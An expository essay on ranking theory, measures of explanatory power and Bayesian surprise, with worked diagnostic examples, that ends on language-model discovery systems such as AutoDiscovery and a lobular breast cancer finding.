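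Huber's *Ranking Theory* illustrates the problem with a woman named Sophia, who trusts weather forecasts completely and expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday. She is most reluctant to give up her faith in forecasts and least reluctant to give up her belief that Wednesday will be sunny. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days, so she stops expecting sun on Wednesday. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts can be wrong, but the theory doesn't determine which she should conclude, because it specifies her new beliefs on Monday without a new ordering of how reluctant she is to give them up.

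Spohn replaced the ordering with numbers. A rank is a whole number that measures how firmly someone disbelieves a proposition, where 0 means they don't disbelieve it. Every possible situation gets a rank, and at least one must have rank 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true, and a contradiction has an infinite rank. A person believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0. If A and "not A" both have rank 0, the person suspends judgement.

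These definitions keep a person's beliefs consistent. They also ensure that a person who believes A and believes B will believe "A and B", which is not guaranteed if belief means assigning a probability above some threshold.

What Shackle lacked, and Spohn supplied, was the conditional rank:

> rank(B | A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A)

The rank of B given A is the extra surprise of B for someone who already accepts A. It leads to a rule for learning. To accept evidence E with firmness *n*, a person shifts the ranks of the situations where E is true by one amount and the ranks of those where E is false by another, so that the lowest rank is 0 in the first group and *n* in the second. The differences in rank within each group stay the same. The result is another complete set of ranks, so the person can apply the rule again.

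*Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, gives the example of someone who knows nothing about a creature called Tweetie but assumes that it is not a penguin. This person learns with firmness 2 that Tweetie is a bird and then, to their surprise, learns with firmness 1 that it is a penguin.

| Possibility | At first | After "bird" | After "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bird that flies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
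| Ordinary bird that does not fly | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Penguin that flies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Penguin that does not fly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not a bird | 0 | 2 | 3 |

After the first report, the only possibility with rank 0 is an ordinary flying bird, so the person believes that Tweetie flies. After the second, the person believes that it does not. If a third report established with firmness 1 that Tweetie is not a penguin, the ranks would return to their values in the middle column.

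Matthias Hild and Spohn proved in 2008 that one can measure ranks. If a person's beliefs change coherently when they give up one belief and then another, those changes determine all the ranks apart from the choice of unit. Shackle had only suggested measuring the smallest differences in surprise that a person can feel.

### The ranking version of Bayes' theorem

By the definition of conditional rank, there are two ways to write the rank of a hypothesis H together with a finding E:

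> rank(H and E) = rank(H) + rank(E | H)
>
> rank(H and E) = rank(E) + rank(H | E)

Setting the right-hand sides equal gives:

> rank(H | E) = rank(H) + rank(E | H) − rank(E)

This is Bayes' theorem with addition in place of multiplication and subtraction in place of division. Each hypothesis gets its own surprise plus the surprise of the finding if the hypothesis is true. If the list of hypotheses is complete, rank(E) is the lowest of these sums, and subtracting it from each sum gives the best hypothesis a rank of 0.

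In the car example, suppose that exactly one of the three causes is to blame. The driver first believes that the battery is flat. The driver then finds that the headlights are bright, and when the driver turns the key, the starter motor clicks but does not spin.

| | Flat battery | Empty tank | Broken starter motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rank | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank of bright headlights, given the cause | 2 | 0 | 0 |
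| Sum | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| New rank, after subtracting 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rank of clicking, given the cause and bright headlights | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Final rank, after subtracting 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When the headlights shine brightly, the driver stops believing that the battery is flat and now believes that the tank is empty. But an empty tank would not stop the starter motor from turning, so the clicking would be very surprising if the tank were the problem. It is unsurprising if the battery has enough charge for the lamps but not for the motor. The driver therefore believes again that the battery is flat, as firmly as at the start, although the next most plausible explanation is now a faulty starter motor instead of an empty tank.

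Without the subtractions, the totals are 2 for the battery, 4 for the tank and 3 for the starter motor. The totals would be the same if the driver had heard the clicking first, as long as each combination of cause and findings kept the same rank. Under Shackle's rule, which takes the largest surprise in each column instead of the sum, the tank and the starter motor would tie at 3.

Because of the subtractions, the final ranks do not show how badly the best explanation fits. The flat battery ends with a rank of 0 even though it needs a total surprise of 2. A program could keep a running total of what it has subtracted and use it as a rough warning that its list of explanations may be incomplete. An ordinary test result has a rank of 0, so fifty of them would not set off this warning, although they would set off one based on low probabilities.

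### Ranks as orders of magnitude

Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, interpret ranks as rounded probabilities. For a very small number ε, a proposition has rank 1 if its probability is of the order of ε, rank 2 if it is of the order of ε², and so on. A person believes "not A" if A has rank 1, believes it strongly if A has rank 2, and very strongly if A has rank 3.

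This reading explains why the ranking rules resemble those of probability. Multiplying ε by ε² gives ε³, so the ranks add. Adding ε and ε² gives a number only slightly larger than ε, so the sum has the lower of the two ranks. The match is exact only as ε approaches zero.

Goldszmidt and Pearl justify the approximation by arguing that everyday probabilities change enormously, and that reasoning about such changes often does not require precise values. In their example, the probability that a new book on a desk is about astrology may be below one in a million, but it rises to nearly 1 if the book's owner unwraps it and sees a sign of the zodiac.

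System-Z uses ranks to reason with default rules, which hold normally but have exceptions. "Birds fly" means that, given a bird, not flying has a rank of at least 1. A person cannot list a rank for every possible situation, so System-Z works out the ranks from the rules. For example, it could start from the rules that birds fly, birds have wings, flying animals are airborne, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly.

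1. The program looks for rules that some situation can satisfy without breaking any other rule. An ordinary flying bird satisfies the first three, so they get priority 0.
2. It sets those rules aside and repeats the search. The two penguin rules get priority 1.
3. A situation that breaks no rules has rank 0. Any other has a rank one higher than the highest priority among the rules it breaks.

A flightless penguin breaks the rule "birds fly" and has rank 1. A flying penguin breaks the rule "penguins do not fly" and has rank 2. The program therefore concludes that penguins do not fly, although nobody specified that rules about penguins override rules about birds. It also concludes that red birds fly, because none of the rules mentions colour.

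But the method cannot conclude that penguins have wings. A flightless penguin without wings breaks two rules of priority 0 and one with wings breaks only one, but both have rank 1. Goldszmidt and Pearl regard this as the method's main weakness. They mention an alternative that adds up a weight for every broken rule.

### Explanation as a change of belief

Explanation can also be defined using only an ordering of situations from most to least plausible. In *Abduction as belief revision* (Boutilier and Becher, 1995), A explains B if someone who came to believe A would then believe B. In terms of ranks, this means that "not B" has a rank above 0 given A.

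Suppose someone thinks the grass is dry and then sees that it is wet. Rain explains this, because the grass is wet in the most plausible situations in which it has rained. Rain on covered grass would not explain it, but the explanation doesn't have to mention that the grass was uncovered, since grass normally is. An exploding milk tanker would also explain the wet grass. Boutilier and Becher prefer the least surprising explanation, so they would choose rain.

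If the person already believes that the grass is wet, almost any other belief would pass this test, including the belief that grass is green. Boutilier and Becher therefore add the condition, for this case, that the person must be willing to give up the explanation on finding that the grass is dry.

The definition does not refer to causes, so wet grass can explain rain as well as the reverse, and every observation explains itself. Finin and Morris's example, in which an engine's knocking does not explain the bad timing that causes it, is therefore a problem here too. Boutilier and Becher acknowledge that their account needs a theory of causation to tell the two directions apart.

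They also define a weaker "might" explanation, which only has to make the observation possible. Fred usually shops at the nearest of three supermarkets, but today he goes to one of the two farther away. His dislike of the service at the nearest store might explain this, though it gives no reason to expect him to choose that store over the other distant one.

Abductive diagnosis of a machine requires the stronger kind of explanation, while consistency-based diagnosis requires only a "might" explanation. Boutilier and Becher illustrate the difference with a lamp that has a bulb and a plug and can be bright, dim or dark. The program is given only the fact that the lamp is bright if both parts work, and it ranks situations with more broken parts as less plausible.

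A faulty bulb or a faulty plug might explain why a lamp is dim, but either fault could just as well have left it dark. If the program's model also includes the rule that the lamp is dim when exactly one part is broken and dark when both are, each single fault predicts the dim light and so explains it in the stronger sense. Boutilier and Becher prove that the two styles of diagnosis give the same results whenever the model specifies the effect of every combination of faults.

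Boutilier and Becher apply the same analysis to Theorist, Poole's system for abductive reasoning, which lets a hypothesis draw on any consistent set of default rules. Being a university student can then explain both having a job, because students are adults and adults usually work, and not having one, because students usually don't work. Boutilier and Becher's stronger definition avoids this by requiring the observation to hold in all the most plausible situations where the hypothesis is true, but it also excludes some reasonable explanations. For example, unsafe sex may explain why a man developed AIDS, even though hearing of it beforehand would not have led anyone to believe that he would.

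### Small surprises and coarse numbers

Ranks add up when several surprising things happen together, but not when one surprising thing could happen in many ways. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of being broken, and a rank of 1 stands for a probability of 1 in 100. "At least one part is broken" then has a rank of 1, the same as "this part is broken" for any single part. Someone who follows the ranks therefore believes that every part works, although there is a 63% chance that at least one is broken.

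Goldszmidt and Pearl accept this drawback. They think it usually does little harm in everyday reasoning, where chains of inference are short, and that having beliefs closed under logic makes up for it.

Rounding causes another problem. On the same scale, a finding that favours one disease over another by 9 to 1 is worth less than half a rank. If a program rounds this to 0, ten independent findings of the same strength also add up to 0, although together they favour the disease by about 3.5 billion to 1. A finer scale would lose less of the evidence, and Spohn allows ranks that are not whole numbers. But a finer scale also makes it riskier to ignore the number of alternatives. If one rank stands for a factor of 3 instead of 100, three separate alternatives of rank 1 are together as probable as something of rank 0.

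Spohn replies that ranks are not tiny probabilities. He would bet his life on something whose probability fell short of 1 by an infinitesimal amount, but not on most of the things he believes. He also cites the lottery paradox as a sign that high probability and belief follow different rules. In a fair lottery, one ticket must win, so at least one ticket's winning has rank 0. Someone who treats all the tickets alike must then give rank 0 to each ticket's winning, and so does not believe that any particular ticket will lose.

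This is a good defence of ranking theory as a theory of belief, but it is less help to someone building a diagnostic program, who may have failure rates and need to know how to convert them to ranks. Spohn says he does not know how ranks and probabilities are related, and recommends developing the two theories separately until someone finds a convincing connection. For the machine with 100 parts, the failure rates are known, and there is no good reason to replace them with ranks.

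### The revival in risk analysis

Shackle's own theory fell into obscurity as economists adopted decision theories based on probability. Derbyshire argues that risk analysts should bring it back. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic of a risk analysis who worried only about the scenarios that nobody had thought of. They suggested a catch-all category for these scenarios, but an analyst then has to give it a probability. People tend to set such probabilities too low. For example, someone may put the chance of being late tomorrow below the total of the separate chances of oversleeping, getting stuck in traffic and stopping to talk to a friend.

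Derbyshire's solution is Shackle's residual hypothesis, which lets an analyst give each new scenario a degree of surprise without changing the others. Degrees of belief can still change, however. The driver believed in the flat battery to degree 3 because the least surprising rival had a degree of surprise of 3. If the driver learns of another cause that would not be surprising at all, that belief falls to 0.

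The analyst still has to judge how surprising the evidence would be under a hypothesis that nobody has spelled out. In the ranked diagnosis of the car, suppose "some other cause" starts with a rank of 2 and makes neither finding surprising. It then ends with the same rank as the flat battery, and the driver should suspend judgement. If it makes the clicking surprising by even one rank, the flat battery becomes the more plausible cause.

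Derbyshire also recommends Shackle's way of making decisions. For each option, people pick out the gain and the loss that most command their attention, considering both size and potential surprise, and compare the options by these pairs. For example, a $5,000 investment might have a striking loss of $10,000 (surprise of 3) and a striking gain of $25,000 (surprise of 4). Derbyshire thinks this attention to extremes might have led the British government to impose a strict quarantine at once in early 2020, instead of waiting two weeks while it modelled the spread of COVID-19. That is hard to judge, because the method would also have drawn attention to the worst economic outcomes of a quarantine.

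The experimental support is indirect. In a randomized trial that Derbyshire and colleagues published in 2025, people building scenarios gave more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for values that were "extreme, yet still probable". Asking about surprise widened the range of outcomes they considered, but the trial did not test Shackle's rules for combining degrees of surprise.

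## Explanatory power as a reduction in surprise

Shackle and Spohn used surprise to measure how firmly someone disbelieves a statement. In *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach and Sprenger (2011) proposed measuring how powerfully a hypothesis explains an observation by how much less surprising it makes that observation. For example, a prehistoric earthquake explains bent layers of bedrock to the extent that one would expect such bends after an earthquake.

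They see this idea in Peirce's phrase "a matter of course", but they require less than Peirce did, because a hypothesis can make an observation much less surprising and still leave it fairly surprising.

Their measure applies only to hypotheses that already count as explanations, and they don't say what makes something an explanation. They need this restriction because the measure uses only probabilities. For example, dim headlights make it less surprising that a car won't start, but they don't explain it. For the same reason, Finin and Morris required abductive rules to express causes.

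### The measure

With h for the hypothesis and e for the observation, the measure is:

> explanatory power = ( P(h | e) − P(h | not e) ) / ( P(h | e) + P(h | not e) )

The score is 1 if the hypothesis guarantees the observation, 0 if the two are independent, and −1 if the hypothesis rules the observation out.

It may seem odd that a measure of surprise uses the probability of the hypothesis. But by Bayes' theorem, the same formula can be written in terms of the observation. Let R be the odds of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its odds before anyone assumes the hypothesis. Then:

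> explanatory power = (R − 1) / (R + 1)

Suppose 20% of the cars that a garage inspects will not start.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Chance that the car will not start | Explanatory power | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak battery | 15% | 80% | 0.88 | 60% |
| Stolen engine | 0.01% | 100% | 1 | 0.05% |
| Cracked windscreen | 5% | 20% | 0 | 5% |

The odds of a breakdown are 4 to 1 against, but a weak battery makes them 4 to 1 in favour, so R is 16 and the score is 15/17, or 0.88. The stolen engine gets the highest possible score, although a weak battery is 1,200 times as probable. A program that always accepted the most powerful explanation would therefore diagnose a stolen engine whenever a car would not start.

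Schupbach and Sprenger do not recommend such a rule. They leave open whether explanatory power is a reason to believe a hypothesis.

### Where the formula comes from

They derive the formula from seven conditions. In plain words:

1. The score is a number from −1 to 1 that depends smoothly on the probabilities.
2. Other things being equal, the score is higher the more the hypothesis raises the probability of the observation.
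3. Adding an irrelevant claim to the hypothesis does not change the score.
4. If the observation would be certain were the hypothesis false, the score does not depend on the prior probability of the hypothesis.
5. The formula is a ratio of the simplest mathematical form that can meet the other conditions.
6. The score is 0 exactly when the hypothesis and the observation are independent.
7. A hypothesis explains the absence of an observation exactly as badly as it explains its presence well.

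Any measure that meets the first four conditions ranks explanations by the ratio of P(h | e) to P(h | not e). Only one formula also meets the other three.

The derivation is only as convincing as its conditions. Schupbach and Sprenger admit that the fourth has little intuitive support. The third is also open to question, because it gives "the battery is weak" and "the battery is weak and the owner was born on a Tuesday" the same score. Most relevant explanation, the method Yuan and colleagues developed for Bayesian networks, would give the longer version a lower score.

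### Adding irrelevant facts to the observation

The best-known rival measure comes from I. J. Good, and the philosopher Timothy McGrew later defended it:

> ln ( P(e | h) / P(e) )

Schupbach and Sprenger object that Good's measure does not change when irrelevant facts are added to the observation. Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, by the movement of atoms. The measure gives his explanation the same score for Brownian motion alone as for Brownian motion together with the mating season of the American green tree frog.

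In the car example, suppose someone adds that the number plate ends in 7, which is true of one car in ten. Good's measure gives the weak battery ln 4, or about 1.39, with or without the number plate. Schupbach and Sprenger's score falls from 0.88 to 0.62.

A finding that contradicts the hypothesis lowers the score much more than one the hypothesis leaves unexplained. In another of their examples, the police suspect Jones of murdering Smith because Jones's fingerprints were near the body and Smith was having an affair with Jones's wife. If a video then proves that Jones was elsewhere, the score for the whole body of evidence drops to −1.

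Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori accept that adding irrelevant facts to what is being explained should weaken a good explanation, but not that it should improve a bad one. Otherwise, anyone could make a bad explanation look better by adding more irrelevant facts. For example, "the coin is fair" is a bad explanation of ten tails in a row. Schupbach and Sprenger (2014), in *Explanatory Power and Explanatory Justice*, reply that if a thousand statements about dice rolls are added, the coin's fairness should be almost irrelevant to the tails and dice rolls taken together, and they say that their measure has this property.

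In many cases it doesn't, because as the combined observation becomes less probable, its odds become nearly equal to its probability, and R approaches P(e | h) / P(e). For the weak battery this ratio is 4, so the score can never fall below 3/5, however many facts one adds. If a coin with two tails was as likely beforehand as a fair one, the score for the fair coin starts at −0.998 and never rises above −0.996. So the measure hardly allows the trick that worries Crupi and Tentori, but it also lacks the property that Schupbach and Sprenger claim for it.

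### Comparing the measures with people's judgments

In *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach (2010) tested six measures against the judgments of 26 University of Pittsburgh students. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. Schupbach tossed a coin to choose an urn, without showing the students which it was, then drew ten balls without putting them back. After each draw, the students marked on a line from "extremely poor" to "extremely good" how well each urn explained all the results so far, so each student made 20 judgments.

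If the first ball is black, Schupbach and Sprenger's measure gives urn A a score of 0.4. A simpler measure, which subtracts P(e) from P(e | h), gives it 0.19. Schupbach calculated such scores for every draw and compared them with the students' marks. He used distance rather than correlation because two sets of numbers can be perfectly correlated and still be far apart. The measure he had developed with Sprenger came closest to the students' marks.

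This gives the measure some support, but the two urns were equally likely at the start, so the urn that better explained the results was also always the more probable one. The students may have been rating probability rather than how well each urn explained the results. To rule this out, an experiment would need a hypothesis like the stolen engine, which explains a breakdown perfectly but is almost certainly not the cause.

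Postma-Nilsenová and Sprenger report a larger experiment, with 671 participants, that separately varied the prior probability of a hypothesis and the strength of its statistical relation to the evidence. People's ratings of an explanation depended on the statistical relation but not on the stated prior probability. That fits the idea that people judge explanatory power by how much a hypothesis reduces surprise. It also suggests that they would rate the stolen engine highly as an explanation.

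### Extra credit and sure losses

Harman's inference to the best explanation treats explanatory quality as a reason for belief. One way to put this into numbers is to update by Bayes' theorem and then give the best explanation some extra probability. Van Fraassen argued in 1989 that such a rule is redundant if it gives the same answers as Bayes' theorem and irrational if it doesn't, because a bookmaker could then offer someone who follows it a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

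Suppose a coin is either fair or biased so that it lands heads 75% of the time, and the two are equally likely. If it lands heads, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that it is biased from 50% to 60%. Ann adds ten percentage points to whichever hypothesis best explains the toss, so the bookmaker knows she will assign a probability of 70% to the coin being biased.

1. Before the toss, Ann sells the bookmaker a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the coin is biased. If the toss lands tails, they cancel the sale and she returns the money. She considers this fair, because the probability of a biased coin given heads is 60%.
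2. She also pays $6.25 for a ticket that pays $10 if the toss lands heads, which has a probability of 62.5%.
3. If the toss lands tails, she has lost $6.25.
4. If it lands heads, she collects $10. She now thinks the coin is biased with a probability of 70%, so she willingly pays $70 to buy back the $100 ticket. She loses $10 on that ticket, which cancels the $10 she won, and she is again down $6.25.

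The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms point out that a gain in one respect may outweigh a loss in another. Douven adds that the sure loss depends on both Ann's rule for accepting bets and her rule for changing her beliefs. He has described a pair of such rules that gives extra credit to good explanations without leading to sure losses.

Douven also argues that extra credit can bring people to the truth faster. He and others have run computer simulations, for instance with coins of unknown bias, in which rules of this kind gave the true hypothesis a high probability sooner, on average, than Bayes' theorem did.

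Ann's coin shows how this can happen. If it lands heads every time, her probability that it is biased passes 90% after three tosses, whereas with Bayes' theorem alone it would take six. A fair coin has a 1 in 8 chance of landing heads three times in a row, but only a 1 in 64 chance of landing heads six times in a row, so Ann will be confidently wrong more often than if she used Bayes' theorem alone.

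She is also less accurate on average if fair and biased coins really are equally common. After one toss, the average squared error of her probability is 0.243, compared with 0.233 for Bayes' theorem. Extra credit can improve accuracy if it offsets an error in the prior probabilities. It can also be worthwhile if reaching a high probability quickly matters more than avoiding some additional mistakes, as it might for a doctor treating a fast-moving infection. Van Fraassen's argument therefore leaves room for extra credit in some cases, but the simulations don't show that explanations deserve it in general.

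People seem to give explanation extra weight when they revise their probabilities. Douven and Schupbach found in experiments that explanatory considerations led people to depart from Bayes' theorem, and *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* (Douven and Schupbach 2015) examines rules that might describe what people do instead. Douven later found that the participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate. One possible reason is that people in urn experiments usually change their probabilities too little, so giving explanation extra weight brings them closer to the answer Bayes' theorem gives.

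### Whether explanation adds to the evidence

William Roche and Elliott Sober attacked the idea from another direction in 2013. They argued that once one knows the observation, learning that the hypothesis would explain it does not change the probability of the hypothesis:

> P(h | e, and h would explain e) = P(h | e)

Suppose good records show that 60% of people with a certain cancer had smoked. A new patient has this cancer, so the probability that he smoked is 60%. Someone then discovers that smoking causes the cancer, rather than a gene causing both. Smoking now explains the patient's illness, but the probability that he smoked is still 60% because the records have not changed.

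Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that explanation can matter without changing the probability, because it can make the probability more resilient to later evidence. In their example, an urn holds 1,000 red and blue spheres. Sally knows a physical reason why the urn must contain equal numbers of each colour, and Tom does not. Both watch ten draws, five of each colour, and both think the next sphere has a 50% chance of being blue.

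Suppose the next ten spheres are all blue. If Tom began by treating every mixture of colours as equally likely, he now gives the one after that a 73% chance of being blue. Sally still gives it 49.5%, because she knows that 485 of the remaining 980 are blue.

The example shows that two people can assign the same probability for different reasons and should respond differently to new evidence. But it is weaker as a reply to Roche and Sober, whose claim was about the current probability. Through her knowledge of physics, Sally also knows exactly how many spheres of each colour there are, and Bayes' theorem already uses that information. Her probability would be just as stable if a reliable friend had counted the spheres and told her the numbers but nothing about physics.

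Roche and Sober's argument is most convincing when the relevant probabilities are already known, as with the cancer records. Without records, learning that smoking causes the cancer would be a good reason to raise one's estimate of the probability that the patient smoked. Lipton had such situations in mind when he suggested using explanation to set priors and likelihoods. He thought it would help people reach roughly the answers Bayes' theorem would give.

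This seems the most plausible role for explanation, but in practice it matters which probabilities the explanation affects. If people judge explanations by how much surprise they remove, their judgments are a reasonable guide to likelihoods but a poor guide to priors, as the stolen engine shows. Using explanatory power to set both would count it twice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty. Suppose your neighbour already gives the best explanations higher priors than you do, but for reasons he thinks are unrelated to explanation. It is unclear whether following Lipton's advice would mean raising those priors, lowering them or leaving them unchanged.

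### Bayesian surprise

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed a different measure in 2005, called Bayesian surprise. It is the distance between a person's beliefs before and after an observation. For a list of rival hypotheses, one adds up the following term for each:

> posterior × log₂ ( posterior / prior )

For the mechanic whose probability of a weak battery rises from 15% to 60%, Bayesian surprise is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.15) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.85), or about 0.77 bits. The number plate that ends in 7 has a Bayesian surprise of 0 because, although it was improbable, it did not change what the mechanic believes about the battery.

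Explanatory power measures how much less surprising a given observation would be if a given hypothesis were true. It differs from Bayesian surprise, which is a score for the observation alone and measures how much someone learned from it.

Bayesian surprise is useful for deciding what to investigate. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known problem with rewarding a program whenever its predictions fail. Such a program may spend all its time watching television static, because nobody can predict it. A program that has learned that static is random gets no Bayesian surprise from watching it.

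In 1987, De Kleer and Williams's circuit-diagnosis program, GDE, chose the measurement that would leave the least uncertainty on average, which is also the one with the highest expected Bayesian surprise. But GDE took its possible faults from the circuit's design. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), Yuh, Park and colleagues instead use a language model to propose hypotheses and Bayesian methods to choose experiments that distinguish between them. Their system predicted results more accurately than other language-model agents on four scientific discovery benchmarks.

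### AutoDiscovery

The most extensively tested system of this kind decides for itself which questions to ask. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, gave language models a dataset and no research question. The system works in a loop:

1. One model proposes a hypothesis that it could test on the data.
2. The system asks a model several times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. The share of "true" answers gives the prior.
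3. Other models write and run code to test the hypothesis, then check the analysis.
4. The system asks the same question again, now with the results, and calculates the posterior.
5. If the average belief has crossed 50%, the result counts as surprising. The system then tends to look for new hypotheses near the ones that led to surprises, but also keeps trying neglected areas.

The published formula for the posterior pools the answers from before and after the test. Suppose the system asks ten times before the test and ten times after. If 8 answers are "true" before and 1 is "true" after, the average belief falls from 75% to 45%, which counts as a surprise. If all 10 are "true" before and 1 is "true" after, it falls from 92% to 55%, which does not count. The rule can therefore miss some of the largest reversals.

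The team ran AutoDiscovery with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with up to 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprising results than other search methods and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

The team had measured surprise in those results with a language model, so it also asked people with science degrees to rate hypotheses from four versions of the system. One version used Bayesian surprise as the reward. The other three used the model's answer when asked whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

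| What the system rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in a model's beliefs worked far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. But people did not find the more surprising hypotheses more interesting or useful than the others.

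### Surprises that earlier findings had predicted

AutoDiscovery asked the model for each prior without showing it what the system had already found. After discovering that income predicts body weight in one group, it could count the same pattern in a similar group as another surprise. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, corrected this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53, so more than a third of the original surprises had not been real.

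Using the corrected score as the reward helped only when the team also changed how the system picked its next hypothesis. The new version skips hypotheses that earlier findings already strongly bear on, removes near-duplicates, and prefers hypotheses unlike any it has tested. In runs of 500, it found about 41 (31%) more real surprises than the original. The team notes that the new version may avoid returning to an old hypothesis even when stronger or conflicting evidence would justify it.

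### A finding about breast cancer

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed AutoDiscovery with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, then tried it on a heavily studied cancer database with researchers at the American hospital group Providence. Majumder, Linak and colleagues describe the work in *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*. They first ran the system without guidance on data from 1,097 patients. It tested 100 hypotheses and classified 27 as positive, but the researchers judged none of them clinically useful.

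A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short comments on the positive results. The system used these comments to test 500 more hypotheses, and the analysis made thirteen of them much more believable. One was that immune checkpoint genes are more active in lobular tumours than in ductal tumours, the more common type of breast cancer. That matters because doctors have regarded lobular tumours as unlikely to respond to immunotherapy, and some major trials have excluded patients who have them.

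The team found the same pattern in a separate group of 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours. The difference was small but statistically significant, with median activity of 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other. They also found more of the relevant immune cells in tissue from 12 lobular tumours than in 6 samples of normal breast. That supports the idea that the immune system is active in lobular tumours, but it does not test the comparison with ductal ones.

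Ai2 (2026) presented this finding in its newsletter as an unexpected signal from AutoDiscovery and did not mention the unproductive first run. The specialist's comments probably helped a great deal, but the second run also tested five times as many hypotheses, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Researchers had already reported signs of stronger immune responses in lobular tumours, partly from the same database. The finding was therefore more surprising to the language model than it should have been to a specialist in the field.

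Searching for surprises also tends to turn up mistakes. Suppose a statistical test detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly supports 5% of false ones. If half the hypotheses are true, 94% of those that pass the test are true. If only 5% are true, as one might expect of hypotheses that seem unlikely beforehand, the figure falls to 46%. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), researchers had used the system to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May 2026, less than four months after its public launch. Majumder and colleagues expect some of the surprising hypotheses from their own study to be wrong, and they lacked the resources to check them all.
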